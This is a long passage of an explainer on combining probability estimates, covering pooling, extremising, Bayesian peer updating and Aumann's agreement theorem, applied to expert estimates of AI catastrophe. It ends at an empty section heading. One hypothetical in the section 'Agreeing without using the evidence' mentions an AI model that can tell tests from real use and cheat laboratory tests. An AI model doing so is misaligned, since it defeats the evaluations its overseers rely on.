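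The linear pool has a good defence against this objection, because the new fact is also evidence about the experts. In this case, someone who gave catastrophe a 50% chance had almost exactly twice as much reason to expect the fact as someone who said 0.1%, so her credibility should rise compared with his. If the analyst adjusts the weights accordingly, the linear pool of the updated answers is also 31.4%, and the inconsistency disappears. External Bayesianity is attractive only if the experts' relative credibility should stay fixed when new evidence arrives, which is hard to justify.

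Another argument connects each pool with a way of scoring forecasts. Suppose someone picks one of the five experts at random and copies their answer. Under the Brier score, the linear pool has the largest guaranteed improvement over this strategy, 0.035 on average whether or not the event happens. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the logarithmic pool has the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.137 on average in either case. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% can receive very different logarithmic scores, but their Brier scores are always close. So a reader who thinks the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, and believes the experts can perceive it, has some reason to average log odds.

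### Evidence that the experts do not share

None of these methods can give a figure outside the range of the answers. That limit can be a mistake if the experts have different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and each of two people has a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each says 75%, so any average of their answers is also 75%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds by nine and say 90%. If the two people had the same piece of evidence, 75% would be right.

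Extremising is a correction for this. The analyst moves the pooled log odds further from a starting point b by a factor a:

L* = b + a(L − b).

In the example of the two people, b is zero (the log odds of 50%), and a should be 2 if their evidence is entirely separate and 1 if it is entirely shared. For n experts with entirely separate evidence, a would be n. For real groups, a is somewhere between 1 and n, and the analyst usually has to guess where.

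Most work on extremising uses 50% as the starting point. With a factor of 1.5, the five experts' pooled log odds go from −3.33 to −4.99, and the probability falls from 3.5% to about 0.7%. Starting from 50% treats every expert who said less than 50% as having evidence against catastrophe, so an estimate of 10% becomes a reason to go below 10%.

That makes little sense if the experts would have given a much lower figure before looking at any evidence. Suppose they all started from a base rate of 1%, perhaps because new technologies have rarely caused disasters on this scale. The experts who now say 5%, 10% and 50% have evidence for catastrophe, and only the one who says 0.1% has evidence against it. The pooled 3.5% is above the starting point, so extremising by the same factor raises it to 6.3%.

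| Method | Pooled figure | When it would be appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | some answers are unreliable and nobody knows which |
| Linear pool | 13.2% | one expert has the right probability and nobody knows which |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.5% | the experts share all their evidence and make random errors in log odds |
| Extremised by 1.5 from 50% | 0.7% | the experts have partly separate evidence and started from 50% |
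| Extremised by 1.5 from 1% | 6.3% | the experts have partly separate evidence and started from 1% |
| Extremised by 1.5 from 0.1% | 17.7% | the experts have partly separate evidence and started from 0.1% |

A lower starting point leads to a higher final estimate, because the experts must have found more evidence of danger to reach their present answers. The starting point matters even more when the factor is larger. If the five experts had entirely separate evidence, the factor would be 5, and the pooled probability would be 85% from a starting point of 1% but about one in 17 million from a starting point of 50%.

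Nobody knows the right starting point for AI catastrophe. Hanea and colleagues note that analysts usually don't know the base rate even for ordinary forecasting questions. An analyst could ask well-calibrated forecasters who know little about AI, and use their pooled answer as the starting point for the specialists. But those forecasters will have read about AI risk too, so their answer may already include some of the specialists' evidence.

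The right factor is also uncertain. Satopää, Baron and colleagues, in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), tested extremising on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters and found that the best factor was probably between 1.16 and 3.92. Applied to the five experts with 50% as the starting point, factors in that range give combined probabilities from about 2% down to roughly one in 470,000. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), derived a factor that approaches 1.73 for large groups. It gives the best worst-case guarantee, as long as each additional expert adds less new information than the last. But they derived it for estimates of quantities, and it is not obvious that it carries over to log odds.

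There is a case for using an extremising factor close to 1 for AI risk, because the specialists share so much of their evidence. Laboratory staff with unpublished results are an exception, and ideally an analyst would extremise only for the evidence that they alone have. A list of probabilities doesn't show how much of this evidence exists, so some researchers try to estimate the amount by also asking people to predict others' answers.

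### Weighting experts by their records

So far all five experts have counted equally. If the ones who said 1% and 5% had much better forecasting records, an analyst might give them 35% of the weight each and the others 10% each. The linear pool would then fall from 13.2% to 8.1%, and the logarithmic pool from 3.5% to 2.8%.

The best-known way of choosing such weights comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. The analyst first asks the experts *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a range, usually as a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, over 20 questions the true value should fall below the range about once, above it about once, and on each side of the 50th percentile about equally often. Each expert gets one score for calibration and another for informativeness,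 which is higher for narrower ranges. The weight depends on the product of the two scores, so experts whose narrow ranges often miss the true value get little weight.

Hanea and colleagues report that weights of this kind have produced more accurate and better calibrated results than equal weights in tests on new questions, but all of that evidence comes from experts estimating quantities. Analysts need many more seed questions to measure performance reliably when experts give probabilities of events, because each event only happens or doesn't. Suppose one forecaster says 1% for every event in a series, another says 10%, and the first is right. It would take about 42 independent events, on average, before the outcomes were 20 times as probable under the first forecaster's estimates as under the second's.

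For AI risk, there are far fewer than 42 independent events of the right kind. Questions about extinction cannot serve as seed questions, and questions about smaller disasters are few and slow to resolve. There are many questions about AI progress, such as when a system will pass a particular test, but skill at answering them may not carry over to judging risk. A forecaster who correctly expected rapid progress may still be wrong about whether powerful systems will be hard to control. Weights based on such questions would favour people who expected fast progress, which might raise the pooled risk estimate for reasons that have little to do with how well those people judge danger.

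Without seed questions, an analyst can look for other signs of a good forecaster. Hanea and colleagues tried many, including narrow ranges, willingness to change one's mind after discussion, the number of distinct reasons given, and results in a quiz on statistics and research methods. Four of the five methods with the best Brier scores on one dataset used the width of people's ranges. Giving more weight to people who changed their minds did best on one measure but was among the worst methods on the others. The researchers did not think the results clearly justified the extra work of collecting this information, and they could test some of the methods on only 25 questions.

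### Can averaging "dissolve" the risk?

The choice of pooling method was central to an argument about *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by Bates that competed for a prize from the Future Fund. The fund, a grant-maker, wanted people to challenge its estimates of AI risk. The essay put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, whereas the arithmetic mean of the same data is about 9.7%.

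The analysis divides the path to catastrophe into steps, such as whether people build very capable AI and whether it is much harder to build a safe system than an unsafe one. Survey respondents gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying one answer for each step produces a "synthetic" forecast, and different combinations of answers produce a large number of them. The 1.6% figure comes from taking the geometric mean of these forecasts' odds.

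The product of several uncertain numbers usually has a lopsided distribution. Suppose half the respondents give each of two steps a 10% probability and the other half give each 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, but the 81% raises the mean to 25%. Bates thought the mean misleading in such cases and preferred to show the full distribution. In Bates's distribution, the risk is more likely than not to be under 3%.

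The critics' main objection was that a geometric mean is the wrong way to average over possible worlds. Suppose a warehouse holds equal numbers of two kinds of boiler that look identical, one with a 1% chance of exploding this year and the other with a 49% chance. A boiler taken at random has a 25% chance of exploding, and if 1,000 people each take one, about 250 boilers will explode. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%, so an insurer who based premiums on it would charge too little to cover the claims.

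If the synthetic forecasts describe worlds that we might be in, the objection is decisive, and the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 9.7%. It can still be true that we are probably in a world where the risk is under 3%, just as buying a boiler from the warehouse can be dangerous even if most of the boilers are safe.

Defenders of the geometric mean replied that the data are people's opinions, not worlds with known chances. A respondent who says 90% may simply have made an error, and averaging log odds may be a better way to cancel out errors. One critic accepted part of this and suggested using the geometric mean to combine different people's answers to each step, and the arithmetic mean for whatever uncertainty remains about the true situation. This seems sensible, but it requires the analyst to decide how much of the disagreement is error and how much is real uncertainty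 about the world, which can't be determined from the survey.

An extreme example shows why that decision matters. Two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One says there is a 50% chance that it will collapse tonight, and the other says the chance is one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about one in three million, which would make the flat safe enough to sleep in. Hardly anyone would sleep there, because the second surveyor may well have missed something. The linear pool has the opposite weakness. If one of ten experts says 90%, the pooled figure is at least 9%, even if the other nine have excellent reasons to say one in a million.

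If the analyst draws the answer to each step independently, a synthetic forecast can also combine an optimist's answer to one step with a pessimist's answer to another. Real respondents are probably more consistent. In the two-step example, if the people who said 10% to the first step also said 10% to the second, the only products would be 1% and 81%, and their mean would be 41% instead of 25%. So independent draws could make even the arithmetic mean too low.

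Bates was right that the whole distribution contains information that any single figure leaves out. That information matters to a funder who could find out which kind of world we are in before spending the money, or whose projects would help only if the risk is moderate. But a funder who must make one decision now, with the same losses at stake in every world, needs the expected loss, which depends on the arithmetic mean.

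### Which pool has scored best?

Resolved forecasting questions provide a more direct test. Satopää and colleagues found that the logarithmic pool beat the linear pool and the median on their geopolitical questions, and that extremising improved it further. The order was similar on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In the table, lower scores are better, and all the pools give more weight to recent forecasts.

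| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Extremised from a base rate of 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised by 1.55 from 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The differences are fairly small. Without the extra weight on recent forecasts, the linear pool's Brier score was 0.138, so adding that weight improved it by more than switching to the logarithmic pool would have. The top two results also somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the base rate of 36% and the factor of 1.55 came from the same questions used to test them. In an earlier test on the site, extremising by a factor of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse than not extremising. The best factor can change over time. Metaculus forecasts were too cautious before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a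 factor that worked well on old questions might have been too large for new ones.

Hanea and colleagues compared 21 methods on up to three datasets. In the first, 25 people judged whether 25 findings from social and behavioural science would replicate. The other two consisted of 155 and 304 questions from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. An extremised linear pool was most consistently the best method, and the plain linear pool was among the worst on at least two measures in every dataset. The differences were again small, with every method's average Brier score on the second dataset falling between 0.09 and 0.10. The logarithmic pool was mediocre on most measures in the replication data, so its advantage over other simple methods does not always hold.

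Extremising did well in these datasets because the average forecast was on the correct side of 50% more than 84% of the time, as Hanea and colleagues found. This may not be true of forecasts about AI risk. Pushing the average further from 50% usually helps when it is mostly on the correct side, but makes the errors worse when it is often on the wrong side. The researchers also had to choose the strength of the correction after seeing the outcomes. Applying the correction that worked best on the replication data to the five experts' mean of 13.2% would give about 0.06%. This figure is not credible, because a correction designed for findings that replicate about half the time has no bearing on an event that may have a tiny base rate.

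The same caution applies to the plain logarithmic pool. It always gives a more extreme answer than the linear pool when the estimates are all below 50%, so part of its success may come from correcting the same underconfidence that extremising corrects. On Metaculus, its logarithmic score was still slightly better after an analyst had extremised each pool by the best factor for that pool, but the two had identical Brier scores. There is no comparable evidence for questions where the true probability may be one in a thousand or lower, since it would take thousands of resolved questions to tell which pool is better. For those questions, analysts have to choose a pool based on what they believe about the experts' evidence and errors.

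### When neglecting the base rate helps

Pooling can also go wrong because all the experts have used the same base rate. Each answer then includes it, so an average gives it too much weight compared with the evidence that only one expert has. Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, show that base rate neglect, a well-known reasoning error, can partly cancel this out. People who make this error focus on new evidence and pay too little attention to how common the event is in general.

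Suppose a disease affects 15% of people, and a patient tests positive on two separate tests that are each 80% accurate. If one doctor sees only the first result and another sees only the second, each should estimate a 41% chance that the patient has the disease. Any average of their estimates is also 41%, but the correct probability given both results is 74%. The average is too low because it counts the rarity of the disease in full but only one test's worth of evidence.

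Suppose that each doctor gives the base rate half the weight it deserves, measured in log odds. Each says 63%, which is wrong, but adding the two doctors' log odds gives the correct 74%. The two half-weighted base rates add up to one full base rate, and the evidence from both tests counts in full. The patient doesn't need to know how common the disease is. If the doctors reasoned correctly, the patient would need to know the base rate to subtract the extra copy.

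Kong and colleagues measure a formula's worst-case loss, meaning how much worse it can do than someone who knows all the evidence and how reliable it is. When two experts reason perfectly, any formula that isn't given the base rate has a worst-case loss of at least 0.0225. When they give the base rate half its proper weight, a suitable formula can reduce this loss almost to zero. The result assumes only two experts, who neglect the base rate to the same degree and whose evidence is independent once the truth is fixed.

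Real people were much less consistent. In an online experiment, 291 participants saw how many red and blue balls two boxes contained and how likely each box was to be chosen. They then learned the colour of a ball drawn from the chosen box and estimated the probability that the ball came from the left box. On average they gave the base rate about 45% of its proper weight, which is close to the ideal for pooling. But about 57% of the answers fell outside the range between correct reasoning and complete neglect of the base rate, and 19% just repeated the base rate and ignored the ball.

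When Kong and colleagues paired up the participants' answers, the simple average did better than all the specialised formulas, with an average loss of 0.0627. If everyone had reasoned correctly, its loss would have been only 0.0091, so people's errors made the average much less accurate. Errors improved the combined estimate only in pairs where all the answers lay within the expected range. In those pairs, the formula for half-neglected base rates had a loss of 0.0063, slightly better than the 0.0068 that the best formula achieved with perfectly reasoned answers.

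An analyst of AI risk could not pick out those pairs without knowing the right answer. There is also no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe that experts could neglect by half. One of the five experts may have started from the history of new technologies and another from what happens when a more capable species meets a less capable one. The pooled figure would then contain two different base rates, each only partly counted.

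## How far should a peer's estimate move you?

An outsider can use a pooling formula to combine a list of experts' estimates. Each expert, however, already has her own estimate and must decide how far to change it when she hears a peer's. We can't say that she gives her peers too little weight unless we know how much would be enough.

Bayes' rule gives an answer in the simplest case. Suppose two experts have the same *prior*, which is the probability they would give before seeing their own evidence. Each then gets a *signal*, a piece of evidence that the other lacks. Suppose also that the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, so that someone who already knew whether the catastrophe would happen could learn nothing about one signal from the other. The strength of an expert's signal is the factor by which it changed her odds, known as the likelihood ratio:

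likelihood ratio = odds after the signal / prior odds.

The other expert can work out this factor from the estimate and the prior, without hearing anything about the evidence itself. She should multiply her own odds by it. Once both have done this, they have the same odds:

pooled odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio.

### Two experts who both say 20%

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If both experts started from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, each signal multiplied the odds by 2.25. Together, the two signals multiply the starting odds by about 5.06, which gives a pooled probability of 36%. If both started from 40%, each signal multiplied the odds by 0.375, and the pooled probability is about 8.6%.

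| Both started from | Each signal multiplied the odds by | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.75 | 86% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 36% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.375 | 8.6% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 5.9% |

Any average of the two answers would be 20% in every row. To distinguish the rows, a survey would have to ask people what they thought before they saw their evidence, as well as what they think now. The calculation is the same as extremising by a factor of 2 from the shared prior.

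It also leads to some odd-looking advice for the experts themselves. Psychologists often measure people's use of advice by the "weight of advice", the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that they move. If two experts both start from 10%, and separate evidence takes one to 20% and the other to 30%, the first should move to 49% when she hears her peer's estimate, a weight of about 2.9. Moving to 25% would seem generous, but it is a weight of only 0.5. If her peer had said 15%, she should move up to 28%, away from his estimate, because his move from 10% to 15% shows that he has also found evidence of danger.

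Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect *synergy*. They illustrate it with an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug. A colleague works it out separately and is 96% confident. The doctor should then become more confident, but any average of the two figures would make her less confident.

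### A simple rule with a hidden 50%

A full Bayesian calculation is usually out of reach. Before meeting a peer, a person would need a probability for every answer the peer might give, both if the event is going to happen and if it isn't. Nobody has these probabilities for a professor she met five minutes ago. Easwaran and colleagues propose a shortcut called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", where a credence is a person's probability. If one person says p and the other says q, both should move to

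pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

This is the same as multiplying the two people's odds. It matches the full calculation if, for example, a person thinks the chance of her peer saying q is proportional to q when the event will happen, and to 1 − q when it won't.

Upco also gives the same result whatever order people meet in, unlike repeated averaging. Suppose someone at 30% averages her estimate with that of each new peer. If she meets a peer at 50% and then one at 80%, she ends at 60%. If she meets them in the reverse order, she ends at 52.5%. By multiplying odds, she would reach 63% in either order.

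The formula implicitly assumes that everyone started from 50%, so for AI risk it goes wrong in the same way as extremising from 50%. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% and hears a specialist say 10% would lower her own estimate to about 0.1%. If the specialist said 50%, she wouldn't change her estimate at all.

Easwaran and colleagues fix this by letting the user choose a break-even point, the answer at which a peer's report is no evidence either way. They imagine three friends in Southern California who want to know whether Saturday will be sunny and all know that 80% of days there are. If each of them says 80%, nobody has learned anything about Saturday, but multiplying their odds would make them 98% sure of sunshine. Dividing the product by the shared prior odds once for every person after the first corrects this. Break-even points of 10% and 40% give the 36% and 8.6%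 in the table, respectively.

The break-even point for AI catastrophe is as hard to choose as the starting point for extremising. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely doesn't help, because the result depends on how one lists them. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50%. Splitting "no catastrophe" into "slow progress" and "fast progress" lowers catastrophe to a third. Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge this old problem and don't claim to solve it.

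### Did the group change its mind?

People often know a peer's estimate but not the prior behind it. The economist Philip Trammell argues that familiarity with a group can help, because someone who has followed it for years may know how its members came to their views. She should defer to them more than a stranger would if they started with ordinary views and changed them after doing research, and less if they held unusual views from the beginning.

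In his example, half of a population are sceptics, who initially give an event a probability of one third, and half are enthusiasts, who initially give it one half. One woman does some research. Everyone knows that it had a 10% chance of justifying a rise of one sixth in her probability, a 10% chance of justifying a fall of one sixth, and an 80% chance of showing nothing. She then announces a probability of one half.

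She could be a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. Strangers should therefore raise their own probabilities by only about two percentage points, which is a ninth of the one-sixth increase they should make if they knew she had found something. But a friend who knows that she used to be a sceptic should raise his by the full sixth, or nearly 17 points. If the friend was a sceptic too, he ends at 50%, while a sceptical stranger ends at 35%. He can disagree with the other sceptics without being arrogant, because he knows what she used to think and they don't.

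The same reasoning applies to the high estimates in AI safety. A safety researcher who entered the field at 5% and now says 25% has multiplied her odds by more than six, while one who entered at 25% and stayed there may have found nothing that bears on the question. The median of 25% at the Summit on Existential Security would be much stronger evidence of danger if most attendees had raised their estimates as the first researcher did, but the survey results give only their current answers. Asking attendees what they used to think would help a little, though they may misremember.

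People can also change their minds for reasons other than evidence. Someone who joins a group may adopt its view because her new friends hold it, so an observer needs to know why her view changed as well as how much.

Another objection is that a group may have had unusually good judgement from the start. If people who take science-fiction scenarios seriously keep being right about AI, perhaps their initial openness deserves some credit. Trammell replies that outsiders can see this record too, so anyone who gives it more weight than outsiders do needs a reason to think the outsiders have misjudged it. That demand is fair but may be easy to meet, since learning a group's record takes time and many outsiders won't have bothered.

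### Can honest people agree to disagree?

So far, people have responded to a peer's estimate once. A much stronger result applies if they can also respond to each other's responses. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior cannot have different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are *common knowledge*. That is, both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on. Neither has to know the other's evidence.

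To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob, including that Alice's probability is 30%. Then any private information Alice could have that is consistent with C must lead her to 30%. The probability of the event given C alone is an average over all those possibilities, so it is also 30%. If C also included that Bob's probability is 10%, the probability given C would have to be 10% by the same reasoning. But Alice and Bob have the same prior, so there is only one probability given C, and their estimates must be equal.

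The theorem doesn't show how people could get to this point. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that people can get there by taking turns stating their estimates and revising them each time, provided that each person's information can take only finitely many forms.

Suppose someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob want the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Alice learns only which of three groups the card is in: 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob also learns only which group it is in, but his groups are different: 1–4, 5–8 and the 9 alone. Each knows how the other's groups are divided. The card is the 1.

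A peer who keeps the same estimate after hearing yours has also given you evidence. Alice says one third, Bob says one half, and Alice says one third again. If her group had been 4–6, Bob's "one half" would have shown her that the card was the 4, and she would have said 100%. She didn't, so Bob can rule out the 4, and he drops to one third.

Real conversations might need many more steps. According to *We Can't Disagree Forever*, two people can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of steps before suddenly agreeing. Perhaps honest experts disagree only because they haven't talked long enough.

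In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that two people with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. He had expected to find something close to the opposite. To get within ten percentage points nine times out of ten, they need about 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. The limit doesn't depend on how much they know, and it still holds if each message is only two bits long. A thousand messages would be a long conversation, but much shorter than telling each other everything they had learned in their careers. Calculating the messages is harder, and Aaronson admits that his procedure for people with limited computing power is not yet practical.

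He also gives an example in which Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice, after hearing this, says 90%. If they have a common prior and reason perfectly, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90% on average, not just to the 10% or 15% she might hope he would adopt out of respect for her judgement. Her 90% already takes account of his 5%, so she has no reason to think the rest of his evidence will lower the figure rather than raise it.

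For the same reason, it is a mistake to dismiss a sceptic about AI risk just because he hasn't studied the arguments. Trammell's example is Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who is much less worried than Yudkowsky and has thought about the subject far less. If Zuckerberg believed that Yudkowsky's estimate came from better information and sound reasoning, he would have moved towards it without hearing the arguments. He hasn't, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's estimate, though it may be weak because the head of a company that builds AI has other reasons not to be persuaded.

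### Agreeing without using the evidence

People can also agree too early. In an example from *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022), Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and estimate the probability that the coins landed differently. Both say 50%, and they would learn nothing by repeating their estimates, but they would know the answer if they showed each other the coins.

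Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this cannot happen when the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, as they are in the simple benchmark. In that case, people who agree have used all their evidence, and people who nearly agree have used nearly all of it. The coins don't meet this condition because, although they are independent to begin with, someone who knows that they landed differently can work out one from the other.

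Evidence about AI could easily be like this. One researcher may know whether a certain model can tell a test from real use, and another may know whether the laboratory relies on tests that such a model could cheat. Either fact alone might barely change anyone's estimate, but together they might change it a lot. The researchers could agree on an estimate of 10% and would discover the problem only by telling each other their reasons.

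### Which assumptions hold for real experts?

Much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem is about its assumption that people have a common prior. Aaronson defends the assumption by asking why two people's priors would differ. If the reason is that they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and what the teachers told them was just more evidence. The same argument extends back to their genes. Someone who learned that she would hold the opposite opinion if she had different genes should trust her opinion less. This is a good reason for modesty, but it doesn't tell her which prior to use instead.

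Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that even a common prior wouldn't guarantee agreement. Aumann's proof also assumes common knowledge of several things, including what the prior is and that both people update on it by Bayes' rule. If either assumption is relaxed, two people can have the same prior and common knowledge of each other's estimates and still disagree. So scientists who still disagree after decades of arguing in person and in print aren't necessarily irrational.

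For AI risk, common knowledge of the prior seems especially unlikely. A forecaster at 1% and a safety researcher at 30% may have started from the same figure. But if each suspects that the other started somewhere else, each will attribute part of the other's answer to that difference and move less. This also makes it hard to show from a debate that anyone has neglected a peer's judgement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) show in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite conversation, "no matter how crazy it sounds", is rational in some context.

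Another person's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", as Econlib quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, but only if it is sincere. A listener who knows which way a colleague slants his answers can correct for it by moving the break-even point. Suppose her own estimate is 10% and he says 20%. If he always says 20%, she should stay at 10%. If he would normally say 5%, his answer multiplies the odds by 4.75 and she should go to about 35%. Outsiders usually don't know which way laboratory staff slant their answers.

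People also need to know how much of their evidence they share. If both experts went from 10% to 20% because they read the same report, the pooled probability is 20%, rather than the 36% that separate evidence would give. Conversation also creates shared evidence. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, one person is 80% sure of something and two others are each 60% sure, with a break-even point of 50%. The two others talk first, multiply their odds, and both go up to 69%. If the first person then treats each 69% as separate evidence, she counts everything the two others know twice and ends up 95% sure, when she should be 90% sure.

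Even when experts have separate evidence, it is usually about how dangerous the situation is rather than about the outcome itself, and this changes how their estimates should be combined. Suppose catastrophe has a 30% chance if AI systems are hard to control and a 2% chance if they are easy to control. Two experts start by thinking these equally likely, so each puts the chance of catastrophe at 16%. Each then finds separate evidence that makes her 75% sure that the systems are hard to control, which raises her estimate to 23%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for catastrophe would give a combined estimate of 32%, which is too high, because the chance would be only 30% even if the systems were certain to be hard to control.

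They should instead multiply the odds that the systems are hard to control, which are 3 to 1 for each expert and 9 to 1 together, so the probability of catastrophe is 27%. Easwaran and colleagues recommend the same approach for the toss of a coin that may or may not be biased. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about chances of this kind, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. It also argues that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to settle disagreements between experts. But they would need to know what the experts think about control as well as each expert's p(doom).

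The reliability of a likelihood ratio inferred from someone's revision also depends on her judgement. If a peer overreacts, so that evidence which should double her odds makes her quadruple them, a listener should use the square root of her factor, which is a weight of one half in Easwaran and colleagues' version of the rule. A peer who underreacts should get a weight above 1, so the listener draws a stronger conclusion from the peer's evidence than the peer did. For example, someone at 50% who gives a weight of 2 to a peer at 80% should go to 94%. If people's errors are large and unpredictable, multiplying can do worse than averaging, as it did in the previous section's experiment with red and blue balls.

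### When to split the difference and when to discount a peer

Moving halfway towards a peer's estimate is right when two people have the same evidence, are equally good at judging it, and differ only because at least one of them has misjudged it. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who read the same weather data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. Both should move to 50%. If both had said 55%, each should go up slightly, to 58% under the example's assumptions, because their agreement makes it more likely that each has read the data correctly.

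Splitting the difference is also a good approximation for people with separate evidence if their shared prior is about halfway between their answers. Two experts who started from 15% and now say 10% and 20% should end at about 14%, close to the average of 15%. The approximation is much worse when both have moved far from their prior in the same direction.

It can be rational to give a peer less weight than this. One's own estimate may already include his evidence, or he might have given the same answer whatever he found. Disagreement alone is rarely a good reason, unless his answer is absurd. If an expert whose estimate is 1% decides that a colleague must be a poor judge because his is 20%, she is counting her own evidence twice, once in her estimate and again in her opinion of him.

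Sometimes a peer's estimate deserves no weight. Suppose two people share everything they know and agree on an estimate, and then the first gathers more evidence while the second learns nothing new. If the first then makes a new estimate, the second should adopt it completely, and the first should ignore the old one.

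## Do people discount evidence that others gathered?

Bayes' rule requires an expert to give a colleague's findings the same weight as equally good findings of her own. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, ran three experiments to see whether people do this. The experiments used coloured balls so that both people's evidence was equally good. In all three, people made less use of a partner's evidence than of their own.

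### Guessing the balls in an urn

Participants try to guess how many of the 20 balls in an urn are red. The rest are white, and participants know that every number of red balls from 4 to 16 is equally likely. They learn about the number by drawing a ball, looking at it and putting it back. In each round a participant has access to two sets of one, five or nine draws each. In some rounds she makes both sets herself. In others a partner makes one set from the same urn, and she can learn what the partner drew.

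Participants in the first two experiments, in Chennai, India, had a financial incentive to share what they knew. The researchers picked one of each pair's guesses at random and paid both partners for its accuracy. An exact guess earned each of them 105 rupees, or about $1.50, and they lost 15 rupees for every ball the guess was off by. Average daily earnings in the group were about 350 rupees. Participants did not learn the right answers between rounds.

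To measure how much people used each set, Conlon and colleagues counted its "net red" draws, the number of red balls minus the number of white ones. Four red balls and one white make three net red draws. They then fitted the equation

guess = a + b₁ × (own net red draws) + b₂ × (partner's net red draws) + error.

If b₁ is 0.5, a participant's guess rises by half a ball on average for each extra net red draw of her own. If people treat the two sets alike, b₁ and b₂ will be equal.

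The 500 participants in the first experiment always learned their partner's draws second. People gave more weight to whatever they saw last, so the table compares the partner's draws with the second set in rounds where participants made both sets themselves. For the other experiments, it compares the two sets within the same round.

| How people learned the partner's draws | Effect of an own draw | Effect of a partner's draw | Shortfall |
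|---|---|---|---|
| **Chennai, 500 adults** | | | |
| Discussion | 0.52 | 0.24 | 54% |
| Report from the experimenter | 0.52 | 0.07 | 87% |
| Report, then discussion | 0.52 | 0.28 | 46% |
| **Chennai, 292 adults** | | | |
| Discussion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 87% |
| Report | 0.59 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Watching the partner draw | 0.63 | 0.37 | 41% |
| Report, one ball at a time | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% (not significant) |
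| Report, with no earlier guess | 0.58 | 0.34 | 43% (not significant) |
| Report before making own draws | 0.74 | 0.34 | 53% |
| **Online, 4,489 adults** | | | |
| Report | 0.52 | 0.43 | 17% |
| Same animation as own draws | 0.53 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Same animation, no clicking for own draws | 0.48 | 0.46 | 4% (not significant) |

After a discussion, people in the first experiment responded about half as strongly to their partner's draws as to their own. When the experimenter simply told them what the partner had drawn, they hardly responded. The estimate was 0.07, close enough to zero that they may have ignored the report.

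The 46% in the third row needs some care because, after hearing the report and then talking to their partner, people also responded less to their *own* draws, with an effect of only 0.36. Within that round, the partner's draws counted for 22% less than their own, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Hearing a report and then discussing it may have brought people close to treating both sets of draws alike, but they made too little use of both, since a pay-maximising Bayesian would have raised the guess by about 0.72 for each net red draw.

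### What the neglect cost

Ignoring a partner's draws made people's guesses worse and lost them money. When participants made both sets of draws themselves, each extra draw in the second set raised their expected earnings by 3.31 rupees. When a partner made the second set, each extra draw raised them by only 0.57 rupees after a discussion, 82% less, and by 0.50 rupees after a report. At those rates, nine draws instead of one would earn a participant about 26 rupees more if she made them herself, but only about 5 rupees more if her partner made them and the two discussed them.

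The regression treats one red ball as equivalent to five red balls and four white ones, since both come to one net red draw. A Bayesian would treat them differently, because nine draws are much better evidence that the urn is close to evenly split. Conlon and colleagues therefore also fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give each set of draws too much or too little weight:

posterior ∝ prior × P(own draws)^w₁ × P(partner's draws)^w₂,

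where each P is the probability of those draws for a given number of red balls. Bayes' rule itself has both weights equal to 1. In the first experiment, people gave their own second set a weight of 1.50, compared with 0.40 for a partner's draws after discussion, 0.46 after a report and discussion, and about zero after a report alone. These estimates are imprecise, and 1.50 could easily be 1. But the ratio between the weights agrees with the simpler method in suggesting severe neglect of the partner's evidence.

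### Did people fail to communicate, or not believe what they heard?

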